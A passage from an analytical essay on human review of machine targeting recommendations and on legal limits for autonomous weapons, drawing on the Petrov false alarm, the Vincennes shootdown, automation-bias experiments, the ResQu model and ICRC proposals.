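A score like the 92 per cent usually measures only how well an image fits a category the software has learned. It does not account for the chance that the video is an hour old or that the enemy has built a decoy. Checking a second source can catch such mistakes, but only if it does not share the first source's errors. Two programs that analyse the same camera feed are likely to be fooled by the same decoy.

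Two cases from the 1980s show people doing these things well and badly, in both cases with only minutes to spare.

### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for American missile launches. It was a tense time. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service notes in its biography of Petrov. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

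Physics Today gives three reasons why Petrov judged the alarm to be false. The main one, he later explained, was that an American first strike would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and five were far too few. He also doubted the satellite technology, and the ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

These reasons match the first three items on the list quite closely. Petrov knew which source had raised the alarm and what its weaknesses were. He had a second source that worked differently, and he had an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the warning did not fit. But the radar could not have detected any missiles until some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first and became strong only as time passed. Petrov had to decide while still unsure, and he later described a "funny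 feeling" in his gut.

He was right. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov told his superiors. According to *The Man Who Saved the World*, a short account from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he flagged the incident as a false alarm despite protocol and pressure to act quickly. Others say he decided not to notify his superiors of a warning he thought was false. Both can be true if he reported a malfunction but not an attack.

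Either way, he passed on a conclusion. In a fuller report, he would have said that the system showed five launches, that he thought it was wrong and why, and that radar would confirm or rule out the launches within minutes. His superiors could then have weighed the evidence themselves, and they would have lost less time if he had been mistaken. But reporting uncertainty also carries a risk, because it relies on superiors to handle it well, and frightened leaders might have heard "five launches" and little else.

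Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. If that was the real reason, the reprimand set a poor example for the next officer who doubted the equipment.

### An airliner in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combines radar tracks and other data for the crew. It recorded this data on tape, so investigators could compare the system's picture with what the crew said. Their findings are in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

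The first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio signal with a code. Only military aircraft send Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft send Mode III codes. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code. As it took off, the sailor responsible for identification selected its track on a console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the device that read the codes did not follow it automatically and kept reading signals from the area around the airport. It picked up a Mode II code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced a possible F-14 fighter, and the track kept that label even though the device never picked up the code again.

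One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. Nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the identification of the aircraft as an F-14.

The second mistake concerned altitude, which matters because an aircraft about to attack may dive. The airliner was climbing steadily and never descended before the missiles hit it. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, when the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began to report that it was descending.

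| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's system (feet) | What members of the crew said at the time or recalled later |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 | 7,000, in a radio warning to the aircraft |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 according to one man, 7,700 according to another |
| 10 (missiles fired) | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Some of these memories may have formed after the event. The investigators traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. But reports of a descent did reach the captain before he fired, and the investigators could not fully explain them. The petty officer may have misread his screen, or he may have called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone under stress is so sure of a story that the mind rejects data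 that do not fit.

The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have caught the error, because a console directly in front of him displayed the altitude. He passed the report on without looking, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

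The ship's report up the chain of command was no better. About three minutes before firing, the Vincennes told the commander of the joint task force that an Iranian F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned. The ship stated the identification as fact, although the only sign of a military transponder was a single reading that nobody had managed to repeat. The task force commander agreed to the attack but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not verify anything. The two main claims he relied on, that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was inbound, both came from the ship seeking his approval, so that approval was not a second assessment. The error also reached Washington, where the first public account wrongly described the airliner as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information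 on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Men on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, assessed the aircraft differently. Two of them judged that it was a pilgrim flight to Mecca and said they had told the officer in charge of weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat to his ship, because of its course, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and what he had seen such flights do before. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he was struck by how little the track behaved like a combat aircraft. The Sides was under the tactical control of the Vincennes by then, but the captain of the Vincennes did not hear of these doubts before he fired.

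### What two famous cases can and cannot show

The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from their combat system, and the investigators said that the captain might not have fired if he had relied solely on that data. This is evidence against trusting human assessment, and anyone who cites Petrov's correction of a machine's error as a reason to keep people in charge ought to cite the Vincennes too.

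An autonomous weapon with orders to shoot at unidentified aircraft that approach and do not answer would also have shot down Flight 655. The investigation does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The system had the right altitude and a transponder code that a fighter could also have sent, and an operator had entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy".

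Officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since the aircraft was still unidentified, close and silent, and the ship was already in a fight. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report alone might not have saved the airliner.

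The larger difficulty is that people remember these cases because of how they ended. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have been just as right as Petrov that night, and nobody writes about the many airliners that crews have identified correctly. Other cases would raise more worry about trusting machines, such as the American Patriot batteries whose faulty automated identification contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen in 2003. The two cases prove that people can correct a bad machine picture and can distort a good one, but they are more useful for showing how this happens than how often. Petrov compared the alarm with something outside the system that had raised it. On the Vincennes, several people could have made a similar comparison by glancing at a console.

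### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a false alert or to miss a danger because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. To find out how often people accept bad advice from a machine, researchers have to control when the machine is wrong.

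Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment with a military task. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

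After each answer, most participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was correct. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, their likelihood of changing depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated a 20 per cent chance of a change for people at the bottom, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. They interpreted this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a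 subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after the algorithm's advice, over 25 per cent of the time if they had got every practice round wrong and 18 per cent if they had got every one right.

These figures measure reliance, not bias, because they count changes towards the right answer and changes towards the wrong one alike. The drop from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experienced people judge advice better or merely that they are more stubborn. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, which supports the first explanation.

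In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, and only those that included advice from the algorithm.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
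|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 per cent understates how often cadets followed the algorithm when its advice was wrong, because it is a share of all the rounds counted, including those in which the advice was right. The last row is the better guide because it comes from a statistical model limited to wrong advice. By that measure, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

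The third row probably overstates aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with advice from the algorithm. That makes roughly 520 rounds with such advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right, the algorithm agreed and there was nothing to change. If so, the figure is weak evidence of distrust of machines.

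The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public, which is little better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after controlling for practice scores, so skill is not the whole explanation. But the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the difference, but accept that their design cannot prove it.

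The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6), whereas the description made no real difference to the public. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, but it could not have helped the cadets to spot errors in this experiment, because the researchers assigned the correct and incorrect advice at random.

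Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their subjects were cadets rather than serving officers, and the researchers recommend repeating the test with sergeants, other services and mid-career officers. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit, were not under fire, and saw only ten aircraft. Staff in a headquarters might see hundreds of recommendations a week from a system that has so far always been right. That record of accuracy may be the most important difference. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so the rare mistakes of a better machine can be harder to catch.

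### Measuring what the reviewer adds

A person may approve every strike and still have almost no effect on which strikes take place. The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that effect. Their model asks how much uncertainty about the final action is left once the machine's output is known. For a system that classifies something as a target or not and then leaves the decision to a person, the formula is

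Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is the final outcome, attack or no attack. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. An even chance of attack or no attack has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the classification is known. It ranges from 0, when the classification fully determines the outcome, to 1, when it leaves attack and no attack equally likely.

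Suppose the software labels half of all objects "target" and half "not a target".

- If the reviewer always follows the label, nothing is uncertain once the label is known. The score is 0 / 1 = 0.
- If the reviewer departs from the label in 1 case in 100, equally often in each direction, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the score is 8 per cent.
- If the reviewer departs from it in 1 case in 10, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the score is 47 per cent.

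Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that detects and classifies objects but attacks only if a person decides to. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has separate information about each object. The person's share depended mainly on how well the person and the machine could each tell targets from other objects. When the machine was more than twice as good at this as the person, the person's share fell below 20 per cent, and at three times as good it was close to 0. When their abilities were equal, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were good and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor. The share rose if the person and the machine's designers disagreed about how serious a mistake would be, because a person who cared more about sparing civilians would depend less on labels that reflected other priorities.

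They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. The operator may take the blame for results that the machine largely determined. The model makes this worry precise and suggests a remedy, which is to give the reviewer information that the machine does not have.

But the score measures influence, not judgement. A reviewer who ignores the screen and tosses a coin would score 1. One who spends an hour on each target, checks every source and agrees with the software each time would score 0, the same as one who presses "approve" without looking. The score is also an average over many cases, so it cannot show how much anyone contributed to a single attack. This version of the model also leaves out time pressure. A low score is a good reason to look into how people are reviewing targets, but it does not prove that they are doing it badly.

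### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

There is good evidence that armed forces now use decision-support systems in several wars, but much less evidence about how carefully people check the output.

The most disputed case is Gaza. Israel's military has used Habsora ("Gospel" in English) to suggest targets and Lavender to search large databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about twenty seconds on a person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military replied that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists and that its databases only help analysts, who must examine each target independently. Drawing on a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting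 the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

If that is correct, an important part of the assessment happened before any reviewer saw a name. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a longer list with more innocent people on it, so the reviewers have more errors to find and less time to find each one.

Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Its defence ministry announced in 2025 that all levels of the armed forces were using Delta. This is good evidence that soldiers have the system, but it doesn't show how they weigh its recommendations.

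The press is the main public source on the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. Bloomberg reported in March that US Central Command was making extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and that information now reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues regard such software as a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier research at Georgetown University had found that, with Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

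That comparison concerns output and does not show how many of the two thousand had spent their time checking one another's work, or whether anyone still does. To judge the quality of human assessment in any of these wars, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the recommendations, how long they took and what share they rejected.

### How much time a target gets

In a day, ten reviewers who each work eight hours without a break have 4,800 minutes between them.

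| Targets per day | Minutes per target, one reviewer each | Minutes per reviewer if two check each target | Reviewers needed for 24 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 100 |

A reviewer with 24 minutes per target can look at the raw video, find out how old the intelligence is, ask for another sensor and perhaps get an answer, but one with 2.4 minutes can only read the label and look at a picture. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, ten reviewers checking 2,000 targets a day at 2.4 minutes each have to find 200 mistakes.

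A headquarters could divide the time unequally, spending one minute on each of 1,800 easy targets, such as radar stations in open desert, and leaving 15 minutes for each of the 200 difficult ones. But it would first have to sort the targets. If software does the sorting and mistakes an inhabited farm for an abandoned one, the launcher beside it would get only one minute of review, even though the danger to the people living there calls for a more careful look at the evidence.

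### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is a minimum review time for each target. A minimum of 24 minutes would hold ten reviewers to 200 approvals a day, however many recommendations the software produced, and the commander would see the rest waiting in a queue. It is less certain whether the extra time would make reviewers more accurate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result does not show the effect of time alone. Reviewers can also meet the minimum by waiting. And a minimum is no use in an emergency like the one on the Vincennes, where the captain had less than four minutes and nobody made a check that would have taken a few seconds. Minimum review times therefore suit targets that staff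 plan in advance.

A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two reviews are independent. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong target in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second sees the first one's verdict and the same label on the same screen, the figure may stay close to one in ten. On the Vincennes, three others supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators were not sure that they had reached that view separately. The crew of the Sides, who had their own radar and were not in the same room, came closer to an independent review. A headquarters that wants such a review has to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer and make sure that a disagreement reaches the person who decides. Doing this for every target halves the time available, as the table shows, so it may be better to reserve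 it for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Better displays can make checks quicker. After the shootdown, the investigators asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large screen and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes would show the captain the evidence itself. A written explanation of why the software chose a label may not work as well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti conclude that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Even a good display helps only if someone reads it, though, and the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes already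 had the correct altitude in front of him.

This supports training people with planted errors, so that checking becomes a habit. The Vincennes investigators suggested something similar in 1988, that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners and send the right civilian codes. A crew that has sometimes been wrong to shoot in an exercise has a reason to look again. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy supports the idea, since planted errors would stop reviewers from getting used to a system that never seems to fail. The West Point results are also consistent with it, but they cannot show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did. The investigators judged that the Vincennes crew had been adequately trained for its missions, which suggests that general training is not enough.

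An army can measure how often its reviewers miss false targets by testing them on copies of past cases. Planting false targets among real ones during a war would be dangerous, because one might be approved and lead to an attack. If the army mixes 50 false targets into 1,000 old recommendations and the reviewers approve 10 of them, they miss about one error in five under those conditions. The army can then repeat the test with 24 minutes per target and with 2.4 minutes, or with one reviewer and with two, to see how much extra time or a second reviewer helps its own people catch errors.

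## Turning a commander's judgement into limits on the weapon

Once a commander releases an autonomous weapon, nobody has to check its targets before it attacks, so there may be no one to reject a false target. The commander's assessment then affects the attack only through the limits set beforehand. For example, a commander who knows that a school bus drives through the valley at three o'clock can protect it by setting the weapon to stop searching at half past two.

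The ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), argues that whoever activates a weapon must make sure that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. That person must also allow for any changes they could reasonably foresee. Nobody can do this for a weapon that may attack anything, anywhere, for as long as its fuel lasts, so the limits have to reduce the possible strikes to a set that a person can think through.

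### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS listed the main limits in paragraph 7 of Box III of its rolling text of 18 December 2025. Agreement on this text was provisional, and the paragraph sets out only what states "should" do.

- Types of target. The weapon attacks only things that fit a profile the commander has considered. This keeps a weapon sent to destroy tanks from attacking a tractor because it is large, warm and moving.
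- Geographical scope. The weapon operates only inside a defined perimeter, so it cannot follow a target into a village that nobody has assessed.
- Duration. The weapon stops after a set time, before the commander's assessment is too old to rely on.
- Number of engagements. The weapon stops after a set number of attacks, so a mistake in the profile cannot repeat itself until the ammunition runs out.
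- Mission parameters. The weapon cannot "significantly" change its own parameters without a person, for instance by learning during the mission. Otherwise it could undo the other limits.

The paragraph also calls for a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, and a way to deactivate the weapon or have it disable itself.

States have limited weapons in these ways before. A contact mine is a crude autonomous weapon, because whoever touches it sets it off. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. A 1996 protocol to the CCW requires measures such as fencing and monitoring for landmines, and limits how long some of them can stay active.

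### One weapon on two roads

An invented example shows why the limits can matter as much as the quality of the weapon. A group of armed drones recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. The drones check each vehicle once and attack every one they identify as military. The commander can send them to a main road with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles, or to a side valley with 20 of each.

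| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Right engagements | Wrong engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 400 | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| Main road after 18 military vehicles leave | 2 | 400 | 1.9 | 4 | 68% |
| Side valley | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |

The figures are averages over many such missions. The drones are equally accurate in all three rows, so the manufacturer could quote the same test results for each. But the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles varies from 1 to 68 per cent, because it also depends on how many vehicles of each kind are present. Testing the weapon cannot provide those counts, so the commander has to get them by assessing the situation.

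Even the side valley may not be safe enough. With an average of 0.2 wrong engagements there, the drones have about an 18 per cent chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle, compared with about 98 per cent on the main road. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Activating the drones on the main road would clearly be indiscriminate, and activating them in the side valley might be. The ICRC wants new rules to confine autonomous weapons to places with no civilians or civilian objects, which is stricter than the December draft.

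Limiting the type of target can help where the commander cannot choose a quieter road. Suppose that 8 of the 20 military vehicles are tanks, and that the drones recognise tanks as well as they recognise military vehicles in general but mistake only one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. If the commander restricts them to tanks, they will make 7.6 correct engagements on the main road and 0.4 wrong ones. The share of wrong engagements falls from 17 to 5 per cent, but the other 12 military vehicles escape. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* also note that a narrower range of targets can leave fewer civilian vehicles that resemble them. Article 36 is a London-based group that shares its name with the legal provision on weapon reviews.

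The rule on mission parameters keeps these calculations valid. If the drones learned in flight and lowered the confidence level at which they treat a vehicle as military, they might recognise 99 per cent of military vehicles but mistake 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On the main road, they would then make about 20 right engagements and 20 wrong ones. A designer might consider this a small adjustment, which is why the word "significantly" matters. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records that the word worried some of the observers whom the Group's Chair consulted in January. The drafters may have wanted to let a weapon change its route or height without approval. A clearer rule would allow those changes and forbid any change to the target profile, the confidence level, the area, the time or the number of attacks.

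### How an assessment goes stale

The side valley looked fairly safe when the commander assessed it. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour then drive in and stay, perhaps because there is fighting on the main road. The table shows what happens if the drones start searching some time after the assessment.

| Hours since the assessment | Civilian vehicles | Wrong engagements | Share wrong if all 20 military vehicles are still there | Share wrong if 18 have left |
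|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 60 | 0.6 | 3% | 24% |
| 8 | 100 | 1.0 | 5% | 34% |
| 24 | 260 | 2.6 | 12% | 58% |

After 38 hours, the side valley is as dangerous for civilians as the main road was. The assessment becomes less accurate when civilian vehicles arrive, but it changes more when the military vehicles leave. That can also happen much faster, since a column can drive away in ten minutes.

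Starting at once does not solve the problem if the drones then stay. They would destroy about 19 military vehicles early on, leaving almost no lawful targets. After that, they would hit a newly arrived civilian vehicle about once every ten hours, and nearly all their attacks would be wrong. Looking at the same vehicles repeatedly adds to the danger. If each look carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake, ten looks would raise the chance for each civilian vehicle to almost 10 per cent. In practice the figure would be lower, because a drone that has recognised a bus correctly once will probably do so again.

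A commander who wants no more than about 3 per cent of the attacks to be wrong could set a limit of four hours. But that limit assumes the forecast of ten vehicles an hour is right. If 30 an hour arrive, the share of wrong attacks after four hours will be 7 per cent, even though the drones will still be operating within their limits.

The law does not say how old an assessment may be when force is used. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most states think this depends on the setting. The faster the situation can change, and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer in time the assessment must be to the use of force. Some states also read the duty of constant care as requiring someone to supervise the weapon throughout its mission and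 to be able to call it off. Others reply that the law demands only precautions that are feasible at the time.

"At the time" is ambiguous, because states also disagree about when an attack begins. In 2019 the United States argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. The ICRC holds that each attack begins at activation, since that is the last point at which a person can assess it. This reading is awkward for a weapon that flies for a day, which would be carrying out attacks on targets that had not yet arrived, but it places the duty at a time when a person can still perform it.

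A stricter approach would limit when the weapon can be launched. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, says that a person must start the weapon while the information they are acting on is still relevant. A commander could apply this by requiring a new count of the traffic shortly before launch and cancelling the mission if nobody can provide one.

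### What a cap on engagements achieves

Suppose the commander lets the drones make only five attacks. On the main road with all 20 military vehicles present, the average number of wrong engagements falls from 4 to about 0.9. The average number of correct ones falls from 19 to about 4.1, so the share of engagements that are wrong stays at 17 per cent. The cap limits how much harm the drones can do, but it doesn't make any single attack more accurate.

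A cap of five attacks helps much less when the assessment is out of date. After 18 of the military vehicles have left the main road, the drones would make only about six attacks without it, so the cap reduces the number of wrong attacks from 4 to about 3.

The greater benefit comes when the drones reach the cap. If they use all five attacks and someone then looks at the pictures, at least three will show civilian vehicles, because only two military ones were left. Anyone who looked would see that the situation had changed. This would come too late for the people in those three vehicles, but it could save others. If the commander authorises another five attacks without looking, the cap will only have delayed them.

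Roff would make such a pause compulsory, arguing that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But it is hard to say what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes accept that a single attack can involve several strikes on several objects, and that the law does not settle how close together they must be. Twenty vehicles in one column might be a single target, while the same twenty scattered among 400 civilian vehicles would be hard to describe that way. A numerical cap avoids having to define a single attack. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent. It exempts some munitions from its ban only if they hold fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to find and attack a single object.

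An enemy can also use up a cap of five attacks by putting out five decoys. This would be a military failure rather than a danger to civilians, but it would tempt commanders to set the cap too high.

### Advance control directives

Limits can also be conditional, so that a weapon behaves differently as circumstances change. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. It is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as missile defences, and for systems so slow that people stop paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol.

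1. The commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow fast systems down and speed slow ones up, so that people can follow each decision.
2. For each scenario, the commander decides what the system may do and what would trigger it.
3. The commander signs a directive. It describes the equipment and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.
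4. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the authorised action.
5. When communications resume, the system sends the commander a record of its actions.

This changes who does what in situation assessment. In Endsley's terms, people do the projecting during planning, leaving the system to perceive and match. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide, whereas a commander preparing a directive may have days to ask what an airliner would look like to the system. Investigators could later compare what the weapon did with what the commander had authorised. Devitt adds a condition from the rules on medical consent: a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not really made the decision and cannot be morally responsible for it.

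Another invented case can test whether a directive applies the commander's judgement or only records it. A directive for the side valley tells the drones to attack armoured vehicles until ten o'clock, but to hold fire if they count more than 40 civilian vehicles. At half past nine they count 45 and stop attacking. The commander had judged a crowded valley too dangerous, and that judgement takes effect even though the commander is asleep.

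Now suppose that the traffic stays at 35, but families from the village climb onto the army's armoured vehicles to escape the fighting. The vehicles still fit the profile and the count is below 40, so the drones attack. The same commander, looking at a picture of children on a troop carrier, might well have called off the attack. Devitt accepts that a system under a directive will not be able to revise the commander's conclusion in this way.

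Lieblich's objection applies to a rule that the drones hold fire in any situation the directive does not describe, because they would have to detect that the situation was new. Decoys are a danger even in situations the directive does describe. In Devitt's example, a sensor mistakes cardboard cut-outs of wheels for an enemy truck.

The medical comparison gives reasons for caution. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. A relative or doctor at the bedside can also read the directive and consider what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances, a safeguard that a weapon lacks. A commander's directive puts other people at risk, whereas patients mostly accept risks to themselves.

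A directive records a commander's judgement in advance, so its value depends on how predictable the setting is. Devitt's less controversial examples include a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship, where a careful planner can foresee most of what might happen. Devitt argues only that a justified use ought to have a directive setting out the justification, not that any particular weapon is acceptable. A directive fits the weak form of the claim about command duties well, because it names a person who must answer for the attack. It satisfies the strong form only where very little can change between the signing of the directive and the strike.

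### Military objectives by nature

The most disputed limits concern the type of target. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances. An object can make that contribution by its nature, like a tank, by its location, like a hill, by its use, like a hotel full of troops, or by its purpose, like a bridge that the enemy is about to cross. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles.

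A tank is likely to remain a military objective between the weapon's activation and its strike, but the status of other objects can change without any change in what a sensor detects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. It has the same shape and gives off the same heat on both journeys. In its longer paper, the ICRC adds that a weapon designed to attack utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. When there is doubt, the law presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian, but a target profile has no obvious way to express that doubt.

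The December draft came close to this rule but would restrict the weapons to "military objects", a phrase that could cover the bus while it carries soldiers. The ICRC nevertheless cites the clause as an earlier version of its own rule. By August 2026 the restriction was no longer in the draft report, and the ICRC proposed inserting the words "restricted to military objectives by nature".

The rule would have military drawbacks. An army that moves its soldiers in pick-up trucks would be safer from autonomous weapons than one that uses armoured carriers, and this might encourage armies to use civilian vehicles. But the rule would not protect the trucks from other weapons, because a person could still identify a truck and approve an attack on it. The attacker would lose the ability to strike such vehicles where radio links are jammed or where there are too many vehicles for people to check.

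Restricting the type of target would not be enough on its own. A tank may stand beside an inhabited farmhouse, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender. The restriction mainly helps with distinction, so the commander still needs limits on area and time to keep expected civilian harm from becoming excessive.

### Weapons that people trigger

The ICRC's other proposal would ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The only other autonomous weapons the ICRC would prohibit are those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. It is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August.

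Much of the case depends on how quickly people's legal status can change and how little of it a sensor can detect. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base may not be attacked if they intend to sell them, but loses that protection during the theft if they intend to help the enemy. Even formal signals are ambiguous. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France understand a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States understand it as a request to talk, so a programmer would have to choose between the two meanings.

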